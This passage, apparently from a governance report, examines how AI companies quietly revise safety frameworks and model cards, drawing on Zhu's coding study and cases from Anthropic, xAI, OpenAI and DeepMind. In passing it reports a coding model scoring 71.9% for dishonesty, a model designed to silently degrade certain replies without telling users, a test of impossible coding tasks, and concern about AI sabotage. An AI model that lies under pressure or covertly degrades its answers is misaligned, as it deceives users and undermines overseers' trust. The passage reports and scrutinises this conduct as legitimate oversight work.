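Zhu found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, counting the few commitments that companies moved to another document. No single company accounted for the pattern. In the study's first version, where the share was 77%, leaving out any one company gave a share between 70% and 79%. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) gives some outside support for the direction of the changes. It covered a third-party review, published before Zhu's study, which concluded that the leading companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols.

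The 75% leaves out new commitments, so it does not mean that three-quarters of all changes weakened or removed a commitment. Of the 392 changes in the eight revisions with an account, 187 weakened or removed a commitment, 54 strengthened one, and 151 added one. Companies therefore strengthened or added slightly more commitments (205) than they weakened or removed. These totals don't show that the frameworks became stricter overall, since a new commitment may be only a statement that the company "may" do something, and losing one commitment can matter more than gaining ten.

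Zhu coded a commitment as weakened when it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which also raises the share a little. Leaving out these mixed cases lowered the first version's figure from 77% to 73%.

The evidence that companies keep quiet about weakenings more than strengthenings comes mostly from the strict reading. On that reading, companies were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings, and the share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient reading, the shares were nearly equal, as companies failed to mention even the subject of 61 of 187 weakenings (33%) and 16 of 54 strengthenings (30%).

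Almost all of the difference therefore comes from partial announcements, which make up about 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. Companies mentioned weakened rules nearly as often as strengthened ones, but were less likely to say whether the rule had become weaker or stronger. Microsoft's phrase "adjusting the cadence" is typical. Such vague wording can mislead readers as an omission can, but it at least shows them which clause to check.

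The result for seven of eight revisions is also less reliable than it sounds, because some revisions had few strengthenings to compare. The first version counted two in OpenAI's revision and three each in Naver's and in Anthropic's version 3.0. Recoding a single strengthening could shift the rate for one of these revisions by a third or a half.

Companies also often failed to report new commitments. Subtracting the weakenings and strengthenings from the totals shows that roughly 62% of additions went unreported on the strict reading and 27% on the lenient one. Companies have little reason to hide promises they have just made, so much of the silence probably has a more ordinary cause, such as summarising a long revision in a few points.

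Zhu connects the gap between weakenings and strengthenings to decoupling, the idea from organisational sociology that organisations keep the formal structure they show outsiders separate from what they actually do. One would therefore expect them to advertise new safeguards more readily than loosened ones. The strict figures fit that idea, but the lenient ones suggest that decoupling, if it is occurring here, affects how companies describe their weaker rules more than whether they mention them.

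### Before and after

The following changes come from three companies' frameworks.

| Revision | Earlier text | Later text | What the company told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | It had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities |
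| OpenAI, Beta to 2 (2025) | "continue to enable external research and government access" | No counterpart | Nothing |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | "we will pause training" until stronger security is in place | A promise to delay "as needed" if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors | A long explanation of why it was giving up unilateral pauses |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | "we will delete model weights" | No counterpart | It was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments" |
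| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | Staff will have ways to raise issues about the policy | Moved to a separate policy on noncompliance | Nothing |

DeepMind's threshold describes when an AI model is speeding up AI research so much that the company should take extra precautions. The old version gave baseline years to measure against and suggested that a doubling would count, but the new version omits both. Under Zhu's rules, removing the "2x" would not matter by itself, because "e.g." marks it as an example, but removing the baseline years makes the threshold harder to apply. In the same sentence, DeepMind also changed "can or has been used" to accelerate research to "has been used" to do so. Read literally, the new wording excludes a model that can accelerate research until somebody has used it that way.

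DeepMind may have had a good reason for the change. The pace of AI progress is hard to measure, and the company could have decided that nobody could check whether it had doubled from 2020–2024 rates. Stelling and colleagues based their warning about missing changelogs on a comparison of successive versions of DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks. DeepMind did publish an announcement in this case, but "sharpened" would lead most readers to expect a more precise threshold.

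In the Beta version of its framework, OpenAI said it would keep giving external researchers and governments access to its models for deeper testing. Version 2 dropped this commitment, and the changelog does not mention the removal. OpenAI may still have given outsiders access, but anyone it refused could no longer cite the commitment.

Anthropic's version 3.0 is the most instructive of the three because the company wrote so much about it. Stelling and colleagues cited it as evidence that a company can weaken a framework openly and give its reasons, which is fair for the pause commitment. But in the first version of the study, Zhu found 86 material changes in the revision and judged that Anthropic had clearly announced only 23.

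Anthropic had promised to delete model weights (the files that contain a trained model) if it could not secure them adequately. A reader who learned that Anthropic wanted more "realistic" commitments might guess that it had dropped some drastic ones, but would not know that this was one of them. The commitment on staff concerns remains in another document, so its substance may not have changed, but someone who read only the new framework would think Anthropic had dropped it.

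Anthropic had also loosened its pause promise once before. Version 1.0, from 2023, committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build more powerful models outstripped its safety procedures, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced the first commitment with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and the second with one to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses. In the first version of the study, Zhu found neither change in Anthropic's account of that revision. The main text of that version wrongly placed the "act promptly" wording in the 2026 revision, but its appendix, which quotes both documents, gave the correct date. Version 2.2 still contained a narrower promise to pause training, which Anthropic openly gave up in 2026.

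### Long accounts and long lists

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long but did not identify most of the changes. The table compares the length of each company's account with the number of separate items in it. It uses the strict rates from the first version of the study, so OpenAI's is 61% rather than the later 57%.

| Revision | Words | Listed items | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
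| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,710 | 11 | 57% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 3 | 73% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 1,971 | 12 | 61% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 863 | 3 | 73% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 6 | 56% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 1,353 | 7 | 69% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 291 | 6 | 81% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 2,139 | 3 | 77% |

Zhu measured these relationships with a rank correlation, which is 0 when two orderings have no consistent relationship and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. The silent revision rate had a correlation of −0.17 with the number of words and −0.58 with the number of items. The difference may be because an essay can use thousands of words to defend a single decision, while each new item on a list usually describes another change. DeepMind's 358-word list for version 3.1 had the lowest silent revision rate of the eight.

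Eight revisions are too few to settle whether listing more items reduces silence. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.58 would still turn up about one time in eight. Microsoft and DeepMind each listed six items, but Microsoft's silence rate was 81% across 21 material changes and DeepMind's was 56% across 27. If more detailed lists reduced silence, the silence rate should also correlate strongly with the number of items per material change. In the first version that correlation was only −0.17, no stronger than the one for length.

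The comparison between changelogs and prose announcements has the same difficulty. In the second version, announcements had a strict rate eight points higher than changelogs. To test whether such a gap could be due to chance, Zhu tried all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight revisions as announcements and the other five as changelogs. In the first version, the gap was about 11 points, and four of the 56 labellings (7%) produced a gap at least as large. The test could not have given a result below 1 in 56, or about 2%, even if the three actual announcements had been the three most silent revisions.

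Companies also choose how to report each revision. Anthropic has published a redline for every revision since version 2.2 except the largest, version 3.0. Detailed accounts may leave less out, or companies may write them when there is less to report.

### Files replaced under the same name

None of these rates includes the nine same-label re-uploads, because Zhu compared only versions with different labels. Seven companies made these replacements, and most were minor fixes like the Microsoft and DeepMind repairs. Anthropic added a link to one changelog, and a line dropped out of the table of contents in another of its files. OpenAI cleaned up punctuation and removed a duplicate passage. Magic, a start-up that makes AI coding tools, updated the rival models' scores that it had used to justify one of its thresholds, but didn't change the threshold.

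Both material changes were in one file from Meta. The company published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, and by 28 March it had replaced it with a different file, still labelled 1.1. The original covered models that would match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Meta deleted "match or", so the framework no longer covered models that only matched them. Meta also changed its rule on when it would not release a model. The rule had referred to a model that brought "a catastrophic outcome" closer, and the new file replaced that phrase with "a threat scenario".

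Meta published no account of the replacement. Its later changelog covers the move from version 1.1 to version 2, but the differences between them depend on which text of version 1.1 the reader saved.

Two of the changes that Zhu coded as not material are debatable. In the same Meta file, "i.e." became "e.g." in a definition, which turned a complete list into examples. Two days after publishing its August 2025 framework, xAI removed "AISI", the abbreviation for a government AI institute, from the organisations credited with helping to identify topics for its biological-weapons filter. The sentence describes past work and contains no promise, so it falls outside Zhu's definition of a commitment, but the deletion might still have mattered to a reader who wanted to know whether a government body had been involved.

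### How reliable the coding is

Zhu gave an agent built on Anthropic's Claude the two versions of each framework, the company's account and a set of written rules, and the agent coded all 710 rows. Zhu then reviewed 244 rows, including every material change the model had marked as low-confidence, and accepted the other 466 after checking 45 of them and correcting one. A program confirmed that the quotations matched the documents, which rules out invented text but not mistaken judgements. There is no sign that Claude favoured Anthropic, but two of the eight revisions were Anthropic's, and a second coder that was not an Anthropic model would have been a useful check.

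No human other than Zhu coded the data. To test reliability, Zhu ran the first pass three more times with the same model and instructions, and compared the results using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The runs agreed closely on whether a change was material (0.92 to 0.94) and on whether the commitment had grown stronger or weaker (0.90 to 0.91). This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but its answers could still be wrong because runs of one model can share the same mistakes.

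Agreement was weaker on whether the company had announced a change, and the silent revision rate depends on that judgement. Zhu puts alpha at about 0.85 over all rows, but many rows are easy to code. A commitment that has not changed needs no announcement, and every xAI change gets the same code because the company published nothing. For the rows where the coder really had to choose between announced, partially announced and silent, alpha was between 0.60 and 0.71. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the statistic, advised relying on values of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from values down to 0.667.

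After the September version of the study, Zhu used a model that had not been given the earlier answers to recode 249 disputed rows, then reviewed the results.

| Code | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 126 | 140 |
| Partially announced | 54 | 134 |
| Silent | 203 | 118 |
| Strict rate | 67% | 64% |
| Lenient rate | 53% | 30% |

The strict rate barely moved, while the lenient rate fell by almost half. Coders evidently agreed much more easily that a company had not fully explained a change than on whether it had mentioned the subject at all. The strict figure of about two-thirds therefore deserves more confidence than the lenient figure of 30%. It also deserves more confidence than the finding that weakenings and strengthenings go unmentioned at about the same rate, because that finding depends on the same difficult judgment about whether a company mentioned the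 subject.

This is the largest correction to the study so far, and it came from Zhu. Zhu published the coding sheet, the reasons for each decision, and a program that can recalculate the results under the earlier codes. A company that disagrees with how its framework was coded can change the disputed rows and recalculate its rate.

Nobody can yet say whether 64% is unusually high. Zhu has no comparable figure for other documents that regulators rely on, such as bank risk policies or aircraft maintenance manuals. The closest earlier study used the Internet Archive to track more than a million website privacy policies, but it did not compare the changes with what the companies had told their users.

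## How a promise is judged when its text has moved

Anyone judging whether a company kept a promise has to find the text in force when the company acted, work out what it required, establish what the company did, and compare the two. After a revision, it is easy to use the wrong text, because the newest version is usually the easiest to find but may not have applied then.

Anthropic went through these steps itself in October 2024, when it replaced version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. On its policy updates page, it reported four ways it had fallen short of the old version. One was that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The new version allowed six months, so the tests would have been on time under it, but Anthropic counted them as late because the three-month rule applied when it ran them.

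### How revision interferes with each step

Effective dates usually settle which text applied, as long as no two texts share a version label. But a company may train a model under one version of its policy and release it under another, so each stage has to be judged by the version in force at the time. If a company breaks a rule by releasing a model in August and drops the rule the following June, the release was still a breach, although the company may then be free to keep offering the model.

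The company usually has the first say in what its wording means. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic undertook to follow the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, wherever the wording was unintentionally ambiguous, and then to aim to clarify it in the next update. This is reasonable because staff need an answer from somebody, but the clearer wording may have been written after the conduct in dispute.

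Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026, set a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1, in force from 2 April, specified that it meant the rate at which capabilities improve. Anyone judging what Anthropic did in March has to consider the ambiguous wording that was in force then.

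A company's conduct can be as hard to establish as the text of its promise. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework, then at version 3.0, called for new risk evaluations after "a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations covered Deep Think because it ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on a new model. The framework had not changed, but outsiders could not tell which model Deep Think was running on.

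Someone who has all the facts can still compare conduct with the wrong version of a promise. If the promise was weakened, judging earlier conduct by the new text can hide a breach, and judging later conduct by the old text can suggest a breach that didn't happen.

### Anthropic's security standard, May 2025

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was a set of safeguards that Anthropic required for its more dangerous models, such as any that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make biological weapons. Its security standard protected a model's weights from theft. In version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic changed this to "basic insider risk" in version 2.2, and the standard no longer covered any insider who had standing access to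 systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March | Version 2.1 takes effect |
| Not public | Anthropic concludes that it cannot rule out that Claude Opus 4 needs ASL-3 |
| 14 May | Version 2.2 takes effect with the narrower security standard |
| 22 May | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 and announces ASL-3 protections |
| 23 May | A critic objects that Anthropic quietly lowered the standard |

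Anthropic lists a redline, or marked-up comparison, beside version 2.2 on its updates page but gives no date for posting it. The critic who objected on 23 May directed readers to the redline on that page, so it was online within nine days of the change on 14 May. It is not established whether Anthropic posted it on the day of the change. The policy also has a changelog entry for the revision, and Anthropic had committed to publishing new text before it took effect.

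Anthropic therefore published the change and did not conceal the new rule. Whether it also gave notice depends on whether it told the people who rely on the rule what had changed, early enough for them to respond. Somebody who checked the page on 14 May would have had eight days to object before the release, but outsiders had little reason to know that the standard was about to apply to a model.

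The prose descriptions were also less informative than the redline. On its updates page, Anthropic called this "a minor revision" that excluded "sophisticated insiders". The policy defined "sophisticated" by access, though most readers would take it to mean skilled. An employee with no special skill qualified if she could request an hour's access to the right system. This definition was in a footnote, and neither the updates page nor the changelog included it. The policy's main text still listed "internal employees" among the people the standard protected against.

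Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. It thought the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's refusals) was more likely to lead to this than theft. For AI that could automate research, it was more worried about sabotage by the AI itself. Critics replied that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, and that the standard still promised protection against organised cybercrime. They also noted that nobody outside the company knew how many employees had the relevant access.

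The critics suspected that Anthropic had failed to meet the old standard and changed the text to fit. There is not enough public information to tell whether they were right. Under both versions, Anthropic had to treat a model as needing ASL-3 once it could not show otherwise. If it reached that point with Claude Opus 4 before 14 May, the old standard applied for at least a few days. Anthropic could still have complied by using temporary measures that gave equivalent protection, which the policy allowed. If it reached that point after 14 May, only the new standard applied.

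When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required ASL-3. That was compatible with the rule, which applied as soon as the company could not rule out the need for ASL-3, but the statement does not show when Anthropic made the decision. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that the company had started work on the safeguards before any of its models needed them.

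Some evidence suggests that security did not weaken along with the text. In October 2024 Anthropic had published plans, which it called non-binding, to remove standing access to model weights and to require a second employee's approval for temporary access. Those controls apply to the people that version 2.2 excluded. If Anthropic carried out the plans, it was providing security that the revised standard no longer required.

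The previous revision, in March 2025, led to a similar misunderstanding. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In the changelog for version 2.1, it said it had dropped this commitment because capability thresholds did not fall naturally into levels. Its updates page mentioned only the replacement, a general commitment to reconsider the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. When Claude Opus 4 came out, a journalist reported that Anthropic might have abandoned the old promise, and later amended the article to say that a document linked from the updates page discussed the change.

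### xAI's honesty limit, 2025–2026

In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a system that lied half the time or more on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will state things it has otherwise indicated are false.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | xAI publishes its framework, with the limit |
| About a week later | It releases Grok Code Fast 1, which scores 71.9% for dishonesty |
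| 30 December 2025 | It publishes a new version that keeps the limit |
| 30 June 2026 | It publishes another version, without the limit and without any account of the changes |

The limit was in force when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, and the model exceeded it by more than 20 percentage points. Gallagher reports that xAI argued the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. This argument has some merit, since a test of lying in conversation may reveal little about a tool that writes software. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it works by itself, as coding models often do.

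On the available evidence, the release violated the framework, and the later text does not help xAI's case. The sentence that Zhu quotes from the December version makes the limit a condition of "system deployment" and has no exception for coding models. If xAI had always intended such an exception, it had four months to add one.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which came in just under the limit at 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison makes sense only if it measures dishonesty.) Whether or not xAI tuned the model to pass, its score mattered only because there was a number to compare it with.

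In the December version, xAI also said it planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. The June version drops the only threshold it had and refers instead to criteria for each risk, with a "margin of security". xAI may have been adapting its framework to the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which calls for safety margins. But according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the code also calls for "clear and measurable thresholds", and Zhu classes the new criterion as qualitative.

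Someone who reads only the June 2026 version will find no limit that Grok Code Fast 1 could have broken. The earlier files were still on xAI's site when Zhu collected them, so the old limit is easy to find, but xAI published nothing that would tell a reader to look for it.

### OpenAI's fine-tuned models, 2023–2025

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework replaced the Beta on 15 April 2025. It added the unannounced footnote that ordinarily exempts models made from a model below the "High" danger threshold. The exemption covers models made by fine-tuning (further training), distillation (training a smaller model to imitate the original) and quantisation (storing the model's weights less precisely). Zhu classes the exemption as a weakening.

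The exemption is sensible for a smaller copy of a safe model, because the copy is usually no more dangerous than the original and repeating every test would be expensive. Fine-tuning is the more doubtful case, because further training can add skills that the original model's tests did not detect.

Suppose OpenAI had released a fine-tuned model on 1 April 2025 and a similar one on 1 May, both without additional measures. The Beta would apply to the April release and the footnote to the May release. A reader who had only version 2 might excuse the April release under an exemption that did not yet exist. A reader who knew the Beta and relied on the changelog would hold the May release to the old rule, and might accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise it had withdrawn two weeks earlier. An incomplete changelog can therefore hurt the company as well as the public.

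The footnote is hard to apply even with the right version. An outsider would need to know how OpenAI made the model, how it had rated the original, and whether the case was ordinary. Readers could also disagree about whether "safety measures" includes testing or only the safeguards that follow from it.

### Promises on ordinary policy pages

Companies also make promises on policy pages that have no version numbers. In January 2024 OpenAI rewrote its usage policies, the rules for what customers may do with its models, and described the new page as clearer. The new page dropped the ban on "military and warfare" uses, which journalists at *The Intercept* noticed within days. OpenAI answered that customers still could not use its tools to harm people or develop weapons, and that some national security work fitted its mission. The new rules therefore allowed a military customer to get help with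 cyber defence, which the old ban had prohibited.

Since 2018, Google's AI principles had listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons. In February 2025 Google published new principles without the list, and reporters noticed the same day. Google referred them to a new blog post in which two executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. The post announced the new principles but did not mention that the weapons pledge was gone, so a reader would have had to compare the old and new texts to find the most important change.

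Both changes were part of a wider shift. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

In early 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' policies, noticed that Anthropic had removed a reference to its 2023 commitments to the Biden White House from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by the commitments and would add a section showing how its work met them. That May, Anthropic still cited them in version 2.2 of its scaling policy as among the commitments the policy helped to satisfy. Deleting a promise from one page is therefore weak evidence that a company has withdrawn it.

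### When a company may lower the bar

A company that learns more about a risk ought to be able to change its rules. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it wrote that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years under it. Some of these lessons were fairly mundane. For instance, testing every three months had led staff to put frequent tests ahead of better ones, so the company had moved to testing every six months.

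Changes made just before a rule applies are harder to accept. One defence of the May 2025 revision is that an honest company would make its changes at that point. It writes the rule long in advance, when it knows little about the model or the likely attackers, and learns most of what it needs to know shortly before the rule applies. Even an unbiased company would then sometimes decide that a lower standard was enough.

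Critics object that a commitment hardly constrains a company that can weaken it just before having to meet it. The new evidence arrives when compliance has become expensive, so the company has the most reason to interpret it favourably. Critics add that companies publish safety policies in advance partly so that outsiders can comment and press for better ones, which outsiders cannot do if the rule changes a few days before it applies.

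A single late change fits either account, but a series of them would be more informative. An unbiased company should sometimes find the evidence worse than it expected, so some of its late changes should make the rules stricter. This test is imperfect because a cautious company may deliberately make its first requirements too strict and relax them as it becomes more certain. It could avoid much of the suspicion by announcing that plan at the start. Anthropic did something like this for one situation in version 2.2, warning that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and urge the American government to regulate.

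Forbidding revision would also have drawbacks. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force a very expensive slowdown while competitors carried on. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, a company under that pressure can relax either its rules or its assessment of the model, and outsiders can compare two versions of the rules much more easily than they can check an assessment.

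GovAI, a research group on AI governance, takes a similar position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers that a company be honest about its constraints rather than make commitments it would not follow in practice, but worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index were more critical, describing the retreat from pause commitments at four leading companies as a "moving goalpost" that had damaged safety frameworks generally.

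Anthropic says it follows a defined process for changing its commitments. When a reporter suggested in May 2025 that the company could update them at any time, a spokesperson rejected the suggestion and pointed to the policy's clause on changes. Under that clause, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change and the board approves it, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic created to oversee its mission.

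This is a good answer to the charge that an executive can rewrite the policy on a whim, but it does not address the objection about timing. The clause sets no minimum period between publication and effect, gives the Trust no veto and does not provide for public comment. The two clarifications in version 3.1 show that outside comments can be useful, but readers could comment only after version 3.0 was in force. A waiting period that applied only to weaker rules would give them time to respond without delaying stronger ones.

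### Grades for texts that have been replaced

Outside graders also have to keep track of versions. The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. The institute collected evidence until 3 June, and a panel of seven independent experts assigned the grades. The institute's grading sheets name the version of each framework, but two of those versions were already out of date.

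| Document | Version on the grading sheet | Latest version on 3 June 2026 | Latest version at the end of July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | 3.2 (29 April 2026) | 3.3 (26 May) | 3.4 (8 July) |
| xAI's framework | 20 August 2025 | 30 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind's framework | 3.1 (17 April 2026) | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The index missed version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, which probably made little difference. That version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and the rules for updates between scheduled risk reports, but left most of the policy unchanged. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) then took effect within days of the index's publication.

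The mistake about xAI was larger. Zhu counted nine material changes in the December version that were missing from the sheets. Five added commitments, three strengthened existing ones and one weakened an existing one, so the D that xAI received for its framework may have been slightly harsh. On 30 June xAI made another 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. By the time the public saw the D, the text it was based on was two versions old, and the grade could have been too harsh or too generous.

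Small errors can change the overall grade. xAI received an F because its overall score was 0.65 and a D- required 0.7. The overall score is the average of six area scores, so another 0.3 for xAI's framework, about one step on the scale, would have earned it a D-. Anthropic's 2.66 was 0.04 short of a B-.

Outsiders cannot recalculate the grades when a framework changes, because the experts chose their own weights for the indicators and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Editions are also hard to compare. xAI fell from a D to an F after the winter 2025 edition, but in the meantime the institute had added two indicators and a panel member, and xAI, for the first time, had not returned the survey.

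The version numbers are in an appendix, and the summary table gives only the companies and their grades. Axios' short news story *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported the grades without naming any version, so its readers could not know that xAI's framework had changed twice since the version the panel graded. Zhu recommends that graders state which version they scored and rescore after each revision, because an old score "measures a promise the developer no longer makes".

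A version number does not always identify a single text. The institute's sheet also lists version 1.1 of Meta's framework and dates it 14 July 2025. By then Meta had published two materially different texts as version 1.1, so neither the number nor the date shows which one the panel had.

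## How model cards and system cards change after release

A safety framework sets out what a company will do, while a model card or system card reports what it did for one model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) discusses a 319-page card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one Anthropic model. In that card, *System Card* (2026), Anthropic explains that its scaling policy requires a published risk analysis whenever a model is "significantly more capable" than all those it has already analysed. Anyone checking whether Anthropic followed its policy therefore needs the card.

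A corrected card describes the model more accurately, but later readers also need the first version, because it is the best public evidence of what the developer knew or believed when it released the model. Suppose a card now reports that a model failed an important test. If the first version included that result, the developer knew about the failure when it released the model. If the developer added the result a month later, it may have learned of the failure only after the release.

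### Late cards and models that change under the same name

Developers sometimes release a model before publishing its card, so no text exists from the day of release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming", but a week later Google had still not published one. OpenAI published the card for its deep research tool weeks after the tool itself. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and dated its card 20 August. A developer can keep testing after release, so a late card is weak evidence of what the company knew on release day unless it dates each test.

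The model can also change while the card stays the same. In January 2026 OpenAI edited the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational. OpenAI kept the model's name and recorded the edit on a separate page, *Model Release Notes*. A friendlier tone is unlikely to affect whether a model can help build a weapon, but it could affect how attached people become to it, which OpenAI also tests.

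Some of the safety a card describes may depend on a system prompt. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to people discussing suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the system prompt on its own website had largely fixed this. Anthropic could change that prompt again without revising the card, and businesses that build on the model with their own prompts would not get the fix.

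### Rerun and corrected results

Developers often print older models' scores beside those of a new one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that its comparison scores come from the latest versions of the older models, so they may differ slightly from the scores published at launch. Two cards can therefore give different scores for nominally the same model without either being wrong. To learn what OpenAI knew when it launched the older model, a reader has to check that model's own card.

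A new scoring method can make a bigger difference. HealthBench tests answers to health questions, and longer answers have more chances to earn marks. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI began adjusting the scores for length and recalculated them for four older models. GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score of the five, 64.2, but the lowest adjusted score, 50.9, because its answers were by far the longest. GPT-5.5 had an adjusted score of 56.5. Comparing that figure with GPT-5.1's raw score would make the newer model look much worse. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.1 only after the adjustment, so which model did better depends on how much one minds long answers. OpenAI published both sets of scores and described the change, so readers can compare the models on the same scale.

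Some revisions correct wrong results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025. On 2 September, Anthropic corrected its figures for a test that gives the model impossible coding tasks. It noted in the changelog that it had already published the right figures on 5 August, in an addendum about a later model. For four weeks the two documents gave different figures, and a reader of the original card had no reason to check the addendum.

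### Edits before and after

The following edits changed something that a reader might have relied on.

| Card | Earlier text | Later text | What the developer told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Anthropic had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1 | It had trained on a mixture of the public training and test sets | The changelog admits the error |
| Claude Fable 5, 11 June 2026 | "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" | Flagged requests go to an older model or are blocked, with notice | A changelog entry and a public post |
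| Claude Fable 5, 25 June 2026 | Alignment risk is "low" | Alignment risk is "very low" | The changelog gives both wordings |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model" | No such sentence | Not established |

ARC-AGI-1 is an earlier version of the abstract reasoning test in the Deep Think case. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the original chart showed scores on the public test set. Anthropic had trained on some of those problems, so the scores could have overstated the model's ability. The company replaced them with scores on a set it had not used in training.

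The Fable 5 safeguards caused a public argument. Anthropic did not want the model to help other companies build powerful AI, so it had made the model less useful for such requests without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison, who quoted the passage about the safeguards on 10 June, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Anthropic soon announced that it would make the safeguards visible. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces the announcement.

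Anthropic made this revision openly, but the changelog is less informative than the announcement. In the changelog, Anthropic wrote that it had "updated the behavior of these safeguards" and now used a fallback to another model. It linked to a post from its developer account but did not mention that the old safeguards were hidden. It also removed the 0.03% estimate from the rewritten section without noting the removal in the changelog. There was a good reason to delete the estimate, since it described safeguards that no longer existed. But Anthropic had explained that hidden safeguards could be aimed more narrowly, which suggests that the visible ones might affect more people, and the section has no new figure.

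On 11 June, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 had "low" where the detailed part had "very low", and Anthropic later corrected the summary to match. This small correction matters because in September Anthropic raised its assessment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, and explained why. A reader who had kept the 11 June version of the Fable 5 card and read only the summaries would see "low" both times and miss the increase.

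OpenAI (2025) called GPT-4.5 "not a frontier model" in the card it first released on 27 February 2025. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* reported that the line was missing from the updated card, which OpenAI linked from its launch announcement. Companies use "frontier" to define which models their safety pledges cover, so a reader might have concluded that GPT-4.5 fell outside them. But OpenAI had run its framework's tests on the model and rated it medium risk, and it explained in the rest of the original passage that GPT-4.5 was its largest language model but added no new frontier capabilities. The deletion probably clarified the wording without changing the safeguards. OpenAI also left the original PDF on its server, accessible to anyone with the address.

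### How developers record their edits

| Developer | Date on the card | Account of edits | Access to earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release date or month, which stays the same after edits | A dated changelog at the front | Old files can remain at their own addresses, but the changelog does not link to them |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Publication date | A dated sentence in the introduction | The web page shows the updated text |
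| Google DeepMind | Month of publication | An "Updated" date in its list of cards | The list links to one card for each model |

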